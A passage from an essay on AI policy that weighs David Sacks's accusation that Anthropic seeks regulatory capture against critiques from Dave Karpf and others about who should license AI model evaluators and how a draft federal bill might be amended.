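Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an official. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies with connections to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. He had been making the charge since at least October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. The main law Anthropic had endorsed at the time was SB 53, which uses a revenue threshold to exempt nearly all startups from its main duties. Amodei answered that hurting startups made no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. That is a fair but limited point, because most of those customers use Anthropic's models instead of training competing ones.

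Like other investors in AI startups, Sacks stands to gain if Congress passes nothing, but so do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Critics on the left use the same word and want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no rules, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. The political scientist Dave Karpf made a similar case in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he was willing to suppose Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI labs to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators invited in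 by a company have no comparable power behind them. The November plan would partly meet this objection by making the evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model.

Karpf and the safety advocates who attacked the October draft have no obvious commercial reason to complain. Their complaints were also easier to act on, because each was about something legislators could change, such as who licenses the evaluators. Bengio had hoped that everyone who wanted strong regulation would unite, but they disagreed over Anthropic's bill. Their argument led the company to promise a rewrite.

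In October, Sacks also said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A sponsor could try to meet that condition by raising the threshold to 10^27 operations or adding a revenue test like California's. The charge of regulatory capture would look much stronger if Anthropic resisted that change without a good safety reason. If Sacks still opposed the amended bill, he was probably never very worried about the startups.
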